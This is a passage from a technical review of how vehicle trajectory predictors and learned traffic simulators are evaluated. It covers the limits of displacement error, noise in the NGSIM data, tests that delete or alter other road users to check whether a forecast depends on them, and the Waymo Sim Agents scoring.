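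CSP-LSTM performs best on the usual measure, RMSE. Its RMSE five seconds ahead, taken over all test vehicles at that moment, is 4.49 m, compared with 5.62 m for IPBT and 6.21 m for BIP-KM. BIP-KM has a lower error than IPBT up to three seconds ahead, but a higher one after that.

### Who goes first at a merge

The first test concerns a car joining the motorway from a ramp while another car approaches in the outermost lane. Dividing each car's distance $d$ to the merging point by its speed $v$ gives the time it needs to get there. The merging car's lead time is the difference,

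$$T_\tau=\frac{d^h}{v^h}-\frac{d^m}{v^m},$$

where $h$ stands for the motorway car, $m$ for the merging car, and $\tau$ for how long before the merge the researchers take the measurement, from one to five seconds. A merging car 50 m away at 20 m/s needs 2.5 s. If the motorway car is 100 m away at 25 m/s, it needs 4 s, and the merging car leads by 1.5 s.

In the recordings, the car with the lead consistently went first. All three predictors reproduced this pattern on both roads with an R² above 0.99, where 1 means an exact match.

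BIP-KM did as well as the others without any data on the second car. It could do this because, if both cars in the example hold their speed, the merging car arrives first and neither driver has to react. A constant-velocity forecast would probably pass too.

### Moving over for a merging car

Drivers on the motorway sometimes change lanes to let a merging car in. Srinivasan and colleagues defined a conflict as a case in which the two cars would reach the merging point within one second of each other, and expected more lane changes in conflicts than in other cases. When they looked back five seconds from the merge on US 101, the frequency of human lane changes differed significantly between conflicts and other cases (p = 0.037), but there was no significant difference in any of the three predictors' forecasts. On I-80 there was no significant difference for human drivers either, which the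 researchers attributed to congestion that left little room to change lanes.

This result is weaker than it sounds because it comes from ten tests of the human data, at five look-back times on each of two roads. If drivers had no such habit and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be about 31%. The look-back windows overlap, so the true chance is somewhat lower. A non-significant result for a predictor also doesn't establish that it differs from people, especially with only 111 merging vehicles in the US 101 data.

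The raw counts of lane changes are firmer evidence. People made more lane changes the further back the researchers looked, and no predictor fully followed that trend. CSP-LSTM had the lowest RMSE but predicted very few lane changes on either road, always fewer than the other two. Missing a lane change puts a prediction off by about 3.7 m, the width of a US motorway lane, which is less than CSP-LSTM's typical error at five seconds.

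Part of the shortfall arises because Srinivasan and colleagues scored only each predictor's most likely forecast. Suppose drivers change lanes in 30 of 100 similar situations, and a predictor correctly gives a lane change a 30% probability each time. Its most likely forecast is to stay in the lane in all 100 situations, so the test counts no lane changes. Drawing forecasts at random in proportion to their probabilities would have produced about 30.

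### Changing lanes behind a slower car

The next test comes closest to car-following, because it involves a driver and the car directly ahead. A driver catching up with a slower car can avoid braking by moving into a faster lane, so the researchers expected lane changes to become more frequent as the time to collision fell.

On US 101, drivers behaved roughly as expected. CSP-LSTM and BIP-KM reproduced much of the pattern, while IPBT predicted a steady rate of lane changes whatever the time window. On I-80, drivers did change lanes at a steady rate, but all three predictors failed for time windows longer than one second, and BIP-KM predicted too many lane changes. Srinivasan and colleagues noticed that the predictors tended to carry a pattern over from one road to the other.

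BIP-KM succeeds on US 101 even though it receives no data on the leader and so cannot link lane changes to the time to collision directly. The link probably comes from the driver's own track, for instance when a car that is catching up has already begun to drift sideways. As with distributions of gaps, matching the statistics does not prove that a predictor responds to the leader.

The driver's other option besides changing lanes is to stay and brake, which *Beyond RMSE* does not test. It measures neither the gap a predicted follower keeps nor how hard the follower brakes for its leader, so it bears only indirectly on car-following in the narrow sense.

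### Coming too close

The last test does involve distances between cars. Srinivasan and colleagues drew a box around each vehicle with a margin of 0.3 m on every side and counted how often another vehicle entered it. They used every vehicle's recorded position for the human drivers. To test a predictor, they moved one vehicle to its forecast position and left the others at their recorded positions.

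People rarely came that close to another vehicle. The forecasts also did so in fewer than 1% of interactions, but all three predictors generally did worse than people, and none of the three was best overall. CSP-LSTM performed poorly in the merging situations on I-80 despite its low RMSE. In most merging cases, IPBT, which checks its forecasts for collisions, was no safer than BIP-KM, which does not account for other cars.

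Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that the predictors struggled with the physical side of driving, specifically leaving an adequate gap. But some of the excess intrusions come from the test itself. The recorded drivers were avoiding their neighbours' actual positions, so shifting a car a few metres at random in dense traffic will make it overlap a neighbour more often. The counts therefore partly measure displacement error a second time. A predictor might also forecast an adequate gap behind a leader it expects to keep moving, and the test would count an intrusion if the recorded leader had braked. Counting intrusions between the forecasts for all the vehicles in one scene would distinguish inadequate gaps from intrusions that arise only because the forecasts differ from the recorded positions.

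### Equal errors, unequal gaps

Srinivasan and colleagues conclude from these tests that "How low an average trajectory error is low enough?" is an ill-posed question. A small constructed example with a leader and a follower supports this conclusion.

Both cars drive at 15 m/s with a gap of 15 m. The leader brakes at 2 m/s² for five seconds. In the recording, the follower starts braking equally hard one second after the leader does. Forecast A has the follower brake at 2.5 m/s² from that same moment, and forecast B at 1.5 m/s². The two forecasts are always equally far from the recorded position, A behind it and B ahead.

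| After 5 s | Recording | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDE | – | 4 m | 4 m |
| ADE (one position per second) | – | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Follower's speed | 7 m/s | 5 m/s | 9 m/s |
| Gap | 6 m | 10 m | 2 m |
| Time gap | 0.9 s | 2.0 s | 0.2 s |
| Time to collision | 3 s | undefined | 0.5 s |

In forecast A, the follower has matched the leader's speed at a comfortable distance. In forecast B, the follower is 2 m from the leader's bumper and closing at 4 m/s. Even if the leader now stopped braking, the follower would need to brake at 4 m/s² to avoid a crash. Both forecasts have a final error of 4 m, which is smaller than CSP-LSTM's RMSE at the same horizon.

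If the leader were an autonomous vehicle predicting the driver behind it, forecast B would wrongly predict a rear-end collision. Forecast A would not show that the driver is less than a second behind.

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) argues that simple error measures are often sufficient where interaction is limited, as on highways. That is reasonable in free-flowing traffic. At 30 m/s with a 60 m gap, a 4 m error changes the time gap from 2 s to about 1.9 or 2.1 s, but in a queue 4 m can be most of the gap.

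### Measurement noise in NGSIM

NGSIM is a poor basis for scoring forecasts on acceleration, even though a follower's response to its leader is an acceleration. Its cameras measured positions, so researchers have to calculate speeds and accelerations from the differences between successive positions, which magnifies small errors.

Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, worked out by how much. If each position has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma_x$, and the positions are $dt$ apart, the errors in speed and acceleration are

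$$\sigma_v=\frac{\sigma_x}{\sqrt2\,dt},\qquad \sigma_a=\frac{\sqrt6\,\sigma_x}{dt^2}.$$

At NGSIM's interval of 0.1 s, a position error of 1 cm produces a speed error of 0.07 m/s and an acceleration error of 2.4 m/s², which is as large as firm braking. The position error is negligible for a displacement score, but it makes the acceleration useless. With positions 0.4 s apart, the interval CSP-LSTM uses, the same position error produces an acceleration error of only 0.15 m/s², but the data show less precisely when the driver braked.

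The effect is visible in the published I-80 and US 101 data. Thiemann and colleagues found that about 10% of the accelerations lie beyond ±3 m/s². Recorded speeds also cluster at values about 0.7 m/s apart. This matters for *Beyond RMSE* too, because time to collision depends on a small difference between two speeds. With a gap of 15 m and a closing speed of 1 m/s, the time to collision is 15 s, but an error of 0.7 m/s in the closing speed changes it to about 9 s or 50 s.

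Smoothing reduces random noise. Thiemann and colleagues smoothed positions with a width of 0.5 s, speeds with 1 s and accelerations with 4 s, but a width of 4 s inevitably blurs the start of a braking manoeuvre.

Smoothing cannot remove some of NGSIM's errors because they are systematic. Coifman and Li (2024), in *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras*, found that the views of neighbouring cameras on I-80 overlapped, which the original researchers had not noticed. A car crossing from one view to the next therefore appeared to cover part of the road twice, which produced false speeds and accelerations at all six boundaries. Coifman and Li extracted the trajectories again by hand and released them. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) compared NGSIM's tracks with the video and found problems at almost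 every stop-and-go wave, where followers have to respond most to their leaders.

NGSIM's flawed recordings of braking therefore affect both what a predictor learns and how its accuracy is measured. Newer drone recordings are better, though *Beyond Lanes* (2026) still had to smooth positions taken from video before calculating speeds and accelerations.

### The Delft benchmark and drivers who take a gap

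The predictors in *Beyond RMSE* were tested on whatever the recordings happened to contain, which was mostly routine driving.

In *Benchmarking Behavior Prediction Models in Gap Acceptance Scenarios*, Schumann, Kober and Zgonnikov (2023) focused on a human driver's safety-relevant choice between moving in front of an autonomous vehicle that has the right of way and waiting. In this literature, "gap" means the opening the driver could take, not the distance between a follower and its leader. If the driver takes the gap during a lane change, the autonomous vehicle suddenly has a new leader.

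The group, at Delft University of Technology, used lane changes from highD (drone recordings of German motorways), entries to roundabouts, and left turns in a driving simulator. They compared two trajectory predictors, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, with four kinds of simpler model that output only the probability that the driver will go. They split the data in two ways, with the test set containing either a random 20% of cases or the most counterintuitive 20%, such as those in which a driver took a very small gap or declined a very large one.

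In the hardest test, each model had to predict at the last moment when the autonomous vehicle could still brake safely. Schumann and colleagues lowered the threshold for predicting "the driver will go" until the model correctly identified every driver in the test set who went. They then counted how many of the waiting drivers it still correctly identified, to measure how often the vehicle could avoid braking unnecessarily. On the counterintuitive cases, no model did substantially better than random guessing on both datasets in this test.

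The score is harsh because a single surprising driver sets the threshold for everyone. The split also keeps such drivers out of the training data, whereas a company could collect more examples of them. The datasets are small, and Schumann and colleagues advise caution about the comparison. Still, a simple logistic regression often beat the other models, so there is little reason to think a bigger network would have solved the problem.

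The benchmark also showed that displacement error can be misleading. The full highD set includes many drivers who may never have wanted to change lanes, so Schumann and colleagues made a restricted version with only those who evidently considered it. On this version, the models were better at telling drivers who would go from drivers who would wait, as expected, but their displacement error was worse, because cars that simply stay in their lane lower the average error on the full set.

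Schumann and colleagues do regard errors along the road as far less dangerous on a highway than sideways errors, which can make a vehicle react too late to a lane change. Forecast B above is an exception. *STEP*, a later benchmark from the same group (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025), again found limitations in widely used testing procedures, and found current predictors vulnerable when the test data differ from the training data.

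### How researchers score predictors now

Displacement error is still the main measure used to evaluate trajectory predictors. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists it as the most widely used kind of open-loop measure. *From Cues to Horizons* (2026) calculates RMSE on the single most likely forecast, which it describes as the standard protocol for highD. In *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones*, Laughter (2026) writes that almost no prediction studies evaluate models by time to collision or required braking.

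Some recent papers look beyond average error. *DONUT* (2025), which introduces a trajectory predictor, reports a manual check of 100 scenes in which even the predictor's best forecast ended more than 5 m off. The forecast was too slow in 27% of the scenes and too fast in 19%, so nearly half of these large errors concerned speed. The check doesn't separate cars following another car from cars on an open road.

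Other studies examine acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. *TPK* (2025) found many physically infeasible steps in both the recordings and the forecasts of a predictor called HPTR. It warns that a network can improve its score by reproducing noise in the recordings. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a related kind of network that generates traffic scenes. In five of six types of scene, the generated trajectories passed the physical checks about as often as the training data. In the sixth, the share with plausible sideways jerk fell from 98.3% to 76.6%, partly because small errors in speed become large errors in jerk.

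Such checks establish that a car could move in the predicted way, but not that a driver would choose to. A prediction in which the following car runs smoothly into the car ahead passes all of them.

*Knowledge-data fusion dominated vehicle platoon dynamics modeling and analysis* (2025) comes closer to scoring the relation between cars. It compares predicted and recorded distributions of two safety measures for lines of vehicles, one based on stopping distance, and reports a close match. For the stopping-distance measure, it gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.013 and a Hellinger distance of 0.386, both standard ways to quantify how far apart distributions are. Under the usual definitions, the divergence must be at least twice the square of the Hellinger distance, which is 0.30 here, so the two figures cannot both be right for the same pair of distributions.

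Researchers who fit car-following equations already have suitable scores. *Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration* (2026) feeds the recorded leader's motion to a model and scores the follower's spacing, speed and acceleration separately. It also scores the whole range of predicted outcomes, so a predictor isn't judged only by its most likely forecast. *Calibration and Evaluation of Car-Following Models for Autonomous Shuttles* (2026) reports that even this field has no agreed standard, and cautions that any single measure can mislead. Reaction times are another possible measure. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) checks a model of human drivers against published brake response times.

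*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) used a cruder test, letting three learned driver models and three car-following equations (the IDM, Gipps and Krauß) drive on a simulated highway. The learned models crashed and left the road far more often than the equations. The equations' low crash rate is unsurprising, because their designers built in collision avoidance. The equations also looked more like the real driving in highD, though that was a judgement by eye.

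## Whether a prediction depends on the right vehicle

A network can forecast much of a follower's slowing from the follower's own recent track, so a low displacement error does not show whether the network uses the leader at all. To find out, researchers have to change the scene and check whether the forecast changes.

### What the follower's own track gives away

In steady traffic, the follower's past speed is enough for a good forecast. Once the follower starts to brake, its own track also shows the braking. The leader's motion improves the forecast most in the short interval after the leader starts to brake and before the follower responds.

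A rough calculation suggests that this interval has little effect on the average error. In the Lyft recordings, followers braked for their leader about 10% of the time. Suppose each bout of braking lasts 5 s and begins 1 s after the leader's. Bouts then occur once every 50 s, and the 1 s interval makes up 2% of all moments. If the follower brakes at 1 m/s², a constant-speed forecast made in that interval puts the car about 10 m too far ahead after 5 s. Averaged over all moments, this adds only 0.2 m to the final error, whereas FollowGen's final error at 5 s was 3.35 m for one human driver behind another. The leader's motion is useful at other times too, for instance to predict when the braking will end, so ignoring it completely would add somewhat more error.

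Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, measured which inputs the prediction networks of that time relied on. They used a variant of Shapley values, which credit each input with its average effect on the score as inputs are added in different orders. On standard benchmarks, the networks used only the past track of the road user they were predicting. On a task with richer interaction, they made some use of other road users' tracks.

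### Deleting road users from Waymo's recordings

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues at Google and Waymo (2022) asked people which road users had influenced a driver, then deleted road users from the data and ran the predictors again. Their benchmark is usually called CausalAgents.

The labellers watched 20-second segments from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of recordings made by Waymo's cars. They marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in the Waymo car's place. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as marked if at least one of them chose it. Labellers who were unsure were told to mark the road user anyway, since wrongly deleting an important one would spoil the test. On average, they marked 13% of the road users in a scene. Of those marked, 24% were chosen by only one labeller.

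The instructions were to mark only the car directly ahead in a queue, even though braking by the first car would eventually affect the Waymo car. The marked road users should therefore usually include the car that the Waymo car is following, along with others such as a pedestrian about to cross.

To delete a road user, Roelofs and colleagues flagged its data as missing at every moment. Each network then forecast the Waymo car's path with and without the deletion. The score was minADE over six forecasts. Deletions improved some forecasts and worsened others, so the researchers averaged the size of the change over all $n$ examples, ignoring its sign:

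$$\text{Abs}(\Delta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\text{minADE}_i^{\text{edited}}-\text{minADE}_i^{\text{original}}\right|.$$

They tested three networks, some in several versions. The table gives the change as a percentage of the original error.

| Network | Original minADE | Marked road users deleted | All unmarked deleted | Equal number of unmarked deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.38 m | 41% | 37% | 16% |
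| Scene Transformer | 0.25 m | 27% | 27% | 9% |
| Wayformer | 0.39 m | 31% | 26% | 11% |
| MultiPath++, trained on all vehicles | 0.90 m | 26% | 25% | 11% |
| Scene Transformer, all vehicles, marginal | 0.31 m | 30% | 27% | 8% |
| Scene Transformer, all vehicles, joint | 0.49 m | 42% | 34% | 10% |

Deleting road users that did not influence the driver changed the forecast error by 25% to 37%, although it should not have affected the forecast. MultiPath++ had the largest relative change, and its version trained on all vehicles had the largest absolute change (0.23 m). The joint version of Scene Transformer was more sensitive than the marginal one, although joint prediction is supposed to handle interaction better. In one edited scene, MultiPath++ forecast right turns off the middle of a straight road. In another, a version trained for too long forecast needless slowing after the deletions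 had left the road emptier. Roelofs and colleagues suspect several causes, including that the networks infer where the road is from the vehicles on it and that the training data contained few such empty scenes.

The last column is more favorable to the networks, which did distinguish between marked and unmarked road users to some extent. Most road users are unmarked, so deleting all the unmarked ones alters the scene far more than deleting the marked ones. When equal numbers were deleted, removing marked road users had nearly three times the effect, at 0.145 m against 0.051 m on average.

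The signed change matters more for car-following. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted everyone who had influenced the driver, the average error rose by only 8% to 13%. A good forecast should move away from the recording after this deletion, because a driver whose leader vanishes can speed up. In the earlier IDM example with both cars at 25 m/s, removing the leader changes the follower's acceleration from −0.3 to +0.7 m/s². But MultiPath++ got closer to the recording in 43% of the examples. We would expect these results from networks that mostly extend the car's own past motion. However, the best-of-six score may hide part of the response, since a network can shift probability towards speeding up and still keep one forecast near the recording.

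The experiment provides less evidence about the leader than readers might expect from its labels. Roelofs and colleagues deleted all marked road users at once and reported no separate result for the car ahead. They tested forecasts only for Waymo's own car. Deletion also tests whether a road user's presence affects the forecast, but not whether its movement does. For example, a network that predicts lower speeds whenever any car is ahead would change its forecast after the deletion, but might not change it if that car braked.

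### Doubts about the labels, and newer networks

Some of the sensitivity to unmarked road users may be correct. In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) point out that labellers judged road users one at a time, while the test deleted them in groups. If two pedestrians block a car's path, the car's behaviour changes only when both are removed. The labels also leave out indirect influence, such as the effect of the car ahead of the leader.

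Rahimi and colleagues avoided human judgement by simulating pedestrians with a rule-based program. They could rerun each simulation with one person removed to measure that person's true effect. Six networks made errors about ten times smaller for people who had no influence than for people who did. They tended to underestimate real influence, especially when it passed through a third person. The network with the lowest displacement error had the largest error in estimating direct influence, more than twice that of the best network on this measure. The pedestrians were simulated, so the error sizes may not carry over to cars, but the results clearly show that a network can predict positions accurately without accurately capturing how people affect one another.

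Newer vehicle predictors look more selective. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) used the CausalAgents labels to test two of them, MTR and EDA. Deleting marked road users changed MTR's error by 62% and EDA's by 73%, while deleting unmarked ones changed them by only 13% and 17%. Jost and colleagues trained the networks on a fifth of the Waymo data, so their results are only loosely comparable with those from 2022.

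They also removed every neighbour, which raised the error of MTR, EDA and a joint predictor called BeTop by 24% to 28%. On another dataset, nuScenes, the error of two other networks rose by only 6% and 8%. These figures may overstate how much the neighbours contribute, because an empty scene is unlike the full ones the networks were trained on.

Jost and colleagues trained one of the nuScenes networks, QEANet, five times, changing only the random starting point. The neighbours that improved the forecast differed between the five copies almost as much as if they had been picked at random. If this holds for leaders in particular, two copies with the same average error could respond differently to the same braking car.

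Jost and colleagues found that a network has a lower error when it receives only the helpful neighbours, and they conclude that many neighbours make forecasts worse. The evidence for this is somewhat weaker than it appears, because they identified the helpful neighbours by comparing forecasts with what happened, and any selection made in hindsight will include some that helped by luck.

### Traffic around an emergency vehicle

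A predictor that relies on a car's own past motion may forecast well only because recorded traffic is mostly uneventful. If so, it should forecast less accurately in scenes where cars often react to other vehicles. *SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates such scenes with an emergency vehicle that passes between queues, crosses red lights and stop signs, or drives on the shoulder. It compares seven learned predictors with the IDM and a constant-velocity forecast.

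Constant velocity had the lowest ADE over five seconds, 1.44 m averaged over seven scenario types. The IDM's was 1.86 m, and that of the best learned predictor, DeMo+RealMotion, was 1.88 m. CSP-LSTM, the 2018 network tested in *Beyond RMSE*, had an ADE of 3.05 m, and BAT, one of FollowGen's competitors, had 7.08 m. These averages give each scenario type equal weight, although one contributes 340 forecasts and another 1,760. Weighting by the number of forecasts widens constant velocity's relative lead, with an ADE of 1.19 m against 1.57 m for the IDM and 1.67 m for the best learned predictor.

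Zhu and colleagues warn against attributing this to the reactions alone. Three of the networks learned from motorway recordings in NGSIM and four from urban recordings in Argoverse 2. None received further training on the simulated traffic. Some networks use three seconds of history and others use five. Each scenario type was simulated once, for 25 to 45 seconds, and the forecasts taken from it overlap heavily.

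The errors also depend on the scoring rule. Four of the networks produce six forecasts each, and if only the best of the six counts, their errors fall to between 0.61 and 0.74 m, about half that of constant velocity. This comparison favors the networks because constant velocity produces only one forecast, but it suggests that they often included a suitable future and gave it too little probability.

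The result is not a test of ordinary following. In three of the seven scenario types, drivers make way by changing lanes or pulling over and stopping, which the IDM does not describe. In the other four, the siren is off and the surrounding traffic follows its normal rules. All the drivers are programs, so a network that predicted human reactions perfectly could still score badly. The benchmark does show that a forecast that doesn't model interaction can have the lowest displacement error, even in scenes designed around interaction.

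### Making the leader brake

A direct test would change only the leader's motion and measure the predicted response. For a network that forecasts from past tracks alone, it could work like this:

1. Select recorded moments of steady following on a straight road, with no traffic light, merging car or other reason to brake. Take the familiar pair, both at 25 m/s with a 40 m gap.
2. Copy the scene and make the leader brake at 3 m/s² during the last second before the forecast begins. Its speed falls to 22 m/s and the gap shrinks by 1.5 m. Leave everything else as recorded, including the follower's track.
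3. Run the predictor on both versions. Any difference between the two forecasts comes from the leader's braking. A network that relies entirely on the follower's history produces the same forecast twice.
4. Calculate the follower's acceleration from the predicted positions. Record how long after the leader's first braking the follower's forecast begins to slow, and how hard it brakes at most.
5. Repeat this for many speeds, gaps and durations of braking, and compare the spread of delays and decelerations with measurements of people in similar situations.

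The edit to the leader's track has to be short, because leaving the follower's track unchanged is realistic only for about as long as a driver might take to respond. If the follower still hasn't reacted after the leader has braked hard for three seconds, its driver would seem inattentive, and the network might reasonably predict no braking.

A simulator that moves vehicles step by step allows a longer test, because the leader can keep braking while the network updates the follower. The network must receive the leader's motion only as it happens, rather than in advance as TransFollower does.

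As a rough reference, the IDM gives the unchanged follower an acceleration of −2.6 m/s² once the leader has slowed to 22 m/s, compared with −0.3 m/s² in the original scene. The IDM has no reaction time, so it can't be used to estimate how long the follower should take to respond. It may also be a poor guide to how braking changes over time. *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (2025) describes a driver who changed lanes into a short gap and kept going at the same speed, then had to brake sharply when the leader braked. When five car-following equations were fitted to the same drive, the simulated car opened up the gap early and braked much more smoothly. A predictor trained on human driving should therefore sometimes predict later and harder braking than the IDM does.

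Human measurements for step 5 exist. For example, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* draws on a meta-analysis of driving-simulator and field studies for its brake response times. Those experiments differ in speed, gap and how hard the leader braked, so the edited scenes would have to match their conditions for a fair comparison.

### The nearest published tests

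No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with a learned predictor and compared both the delay and the deceleration with human data, though several have done parts of it.

The closest test is *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for learned simulators. It replaced the autonomous vehicle's recorded motion in 2,636 scenes and let six simulators move the surrounding traffic. In 937 of these scenes, the vehicle kept roughly its recorded path but drove faster, slowed down or stopped. The researchers chose new motions that would cause trouble if the other vehicles didn't react. When the other vehicles replayed their recorded motion, they were at fault in 0.98 collisions per scene.

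All six simulators reduced that number, so they reacted to some extent. The best, TrajTok, still had 0.14 such collisions per scene, or about one in every seven scenes. When TrajTok also controlled the autonomous vehicle, so that the vehicle's behavior was no longer unexpected, the figure was 0.01. Simulators that matched the recordings more closely did not always react better. MTR's forecasts were further from the recordings than those of another simulator, CTG (2.55 m against 1.94 m), but MTR had less than a quarter as many collisions with the altered vehicle. In one merging scene, CTG kept the car behind close to its recorded track and drove it into the autonomous vehicle, while CATK slowed that car, but not enough.

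Zhang and colleagues count collisions and times to collision below half a second. A simulated follower that brakes two seconds late but narrowly misses the leader has no collision, and one that brakes far too hard also meets the criteria if its deceleration stays under 6 m/s². Their main results also combine vehicles that slowed or stopped with those that turned or changed lanes unexpectedly.

*CausalDrive* (2026) reports that, when the model received the instruction "Polite", the neighbouring vehicles it generated slowed down in 82% of cases after the autonomous vehicle forced its way in front of them. This rate does not measure how soon or how hard they braked.

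*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) applies the paired design of steps 2 and 3 to camera images, comparing a driving model's plans with and without a stationary car or a pedestrian inserted into its path. Four of the six models barely reacted. When they hit the object, their speed was less than 2 km/h lower than under the plan made without it. The other two, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, reacted more, but on their own kind of data they described the inserted car as stationary in only 33% and 24% of cases. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that training may have biased these two models toward treating vehicles ahead as moving. The benchmark concerns a model's plan for its own car, though, and the obstacle never brakes.

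*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) illustrates why step 2 leaves the follower's track alone. The paper reruns a simulated scene after changing the speed of the car that carries the camera. If that car accelerates, the leader looks larger in the image, much as it would if the leader had braked. The paper therefore treats its scenes in which the leader brakes as confounded, because a network's output may reflect the change in viewpoint.

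*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) is a crash-risk study that does alter the leader's behavior. It copies a simulated two-car scene at a chosen moment, makes the leader in the copy brake at a set rate, and records the smallest gap between the cars. It repeats this for a total of 4,200 runs. An IDM controls the follower. With the default parameters, the follower never hit the leader, so the researchers varied them to represent drivers from timid to aggressive and obtain realistic short gaps. Replacing the IDM with a learned predictor would provide most of the missing test, and the IDM runs could serve as the comparison until someone adds matched human data.

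## Learned traffic simulators compared with traffic equations on Waymo's data

A learned simulator drives every vehicle in a scene step by step, so a vehicle that did not respond to the one ahead would hit it whenever traffic slowed. Simulators therefore provide the strongest evidence that a general network can learn car following from recordings, without a built-in equation.

Developers use such simulators to test the software of autonomous vehicles. They could instead replay recorded traffic around the vehicle, but the recorded drivers would not react if the vehicle did something new. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes replayed drivers as too aggressive for this reason, and drivers that obey the IDM as too accommodating. It introduces a public competition to simulate drivers somewhere in between.

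### How SMART moves each vehicle

Distelzweig and colleagues simulated the traffic around their planner with SMART (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a network that topped the competition's leaderboard in 2024. Several of the best later entries build on it. SMART picks each vehicle's next half-second of movement from a fixed set, much as a language model picks the next piece of text from a fixed vocabulary.

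Wu and colleagues built the vocabulary by cutting recorded tracks into half-second pieces and grouping similar ones. Their version with 7 million parameters has 1,024 standard movements for vehicles. One might be 12.5 m straight ahead, the distance a car at 25 m/s travels in half a second. Others are shorter, longer or curved.

At each step, the network uses attention to combine a car's past movements, the nearby pieces of road, and the movements and relative positions of other road users within 50 m. It then assigns a probability to every movement in the vocabulary, and the simulator draws one of the five most likely at random. The simulator moves all vehicles at once and gives the network their new positions. Sixteen steps simulate 8 s of traffic.

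Suppose the simulator samples a movement of 11.5 m for a leading car and 12.5 m for its follower. The gap is now a metre shorter, and at the next step the network can give the follower's shorter movements a higher probability. It can learn to do this without an explicit rule, because training pushes it to give a high probability to whatever the real driver did next, and real followers slow down after their leaders.

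The follower can't respond within a half-second step, which does little harm because people also take time to react. The 50 m range is a bigger limitation. A car at 25 m/s that detected a stationary queue only at 50 m would have to brake at 6.25 m/s² to stop in time, whereas a car at 15 m/s would need only 2.25 m/s². Waymo's recordings come mostly from city streets, where the short range matters less than on a freeway.

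### Scoring 32 futures

In the Waymo challenge, a simulator receives about a second of a recorded scene with up to 128 road users and must produce 32 versions of the next 8 seconds. The score depends on how probable the real traffic is, as estimated from those versions.

The scoring program takes one vehicle and one measurement, such as speed, and sorts the values from all 32 futures into bins. If 40% of the simulated speeds fall into the same bin as the real speed at some moment, that moment counts as 0.4. Over $n$ moments, the vehicle's score is the geometric mean

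$$m=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t)\right)^{1/n},$$

where $x_t$ is the real value at moment $t$ and $p(x_t)$ is the share of simulated values in its bin. A vehicle with 0.4 at half the moments and 0.1 at the rest scores 0.2. Even a copy of the recording scores below 1 on speed, because a real car's speed changes and spreads over several bins.

The overall "realism" score is a weighted average. *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists the weights for 2025. Collisions and leaving the road count for 25% each, distance to the nearest object and time to collision for 10% each, and speed and acceleration for 5% each. The other 20% covers turning, distance to the road edge and red lights. Waymo revises the scoring rules every year, so scores from different years are not comparable. For example, the SMART model with 7 million parameters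 scored 0.659 under the 2023 rules and 0.759 under the 2024 rules.

This is a more demanding test than displacement error. In the results listed by Wu and colleagues, QCNeXt's best future was on average 1.08 m from the recording, compared with 1.75 m for SMART, yet its realism score was 0.454, compared with SMART's 0.659. Constant velocity, which had the lowest displacement error in SIREN-Bench, scored just 0.287 in the tests by Montali and colleagues, partly because all 32 of its submitted futures were identical. It also did badly on collisions, scoring 0.345, where a copy of the recording scores 1. Still, entries with a lower best-of-32 displacement error tended to have higher realism. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, however, reports growing evidence that displacement error correlates poorly with the quality of closed-loop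 simulation.

Driving that is safe but unlike a person's also scores lower. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) describes simulated drivers that learn by practising against copies of themselves. Trained without human data, they scored 0.68, losing the most points on motion and interaction, with low scores for speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest object. A version of SMART scored 0.755 even though it collided more often.

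### What the score leaves out about following

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that the distance measurement can show when simulated drivers follow too closely or leave too large a gap. This is true if the leader is the nearest object, but if another car is driving 1.5 m to the side, the follower could halve its gap from 20 m to 10 m without changing the measurement.

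Time to collision comes closer to measuring car-following, because the program calculates it only for the object directly ahead, which it identifies by heading and sideways distance. But good and bad simulators get similar scores on it. In 2023, a baseline that placed road users at random scored 0.734, one that kept them at constant velocity scored 0.737, and a copy of the recording scored 0.881. This is probably partly because at most moments a vehicle either has no leader or is not closing in on one.

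Reaction time also has little effect on the score. Montali and colleagues did not want to require simulated drivers to act at exactly the recorded moments, so the program pools each vehicle's values over the whole 8 s. A follower that brakes two seconds late can have the same collection of accelerations as one that brakes on time. The delay affects the score only by changing the distances and times to collision. The program also scores each measurement separately, so it never checks whether the hard braking happened when the gap was short.

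Finally, entrants simulate the autonomous vehicle as well as the traffic around it, so the leader never does anything that the entrant's own model would not choose. ReactSim-Bench added such behavior, and even TrajTok, the best simulator in that test, then collided far more often.

### SUMO and its safe speed

SUMO is an open-source traffic simulator that transport engineers have used for over two decades. In *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, Liang (2025) converted Waymo's scenes into SUMO's format and entered SUMO in the challenge. In this set-up, SUMO has fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, compared with about 8 million in the version of SMART that Liang used.

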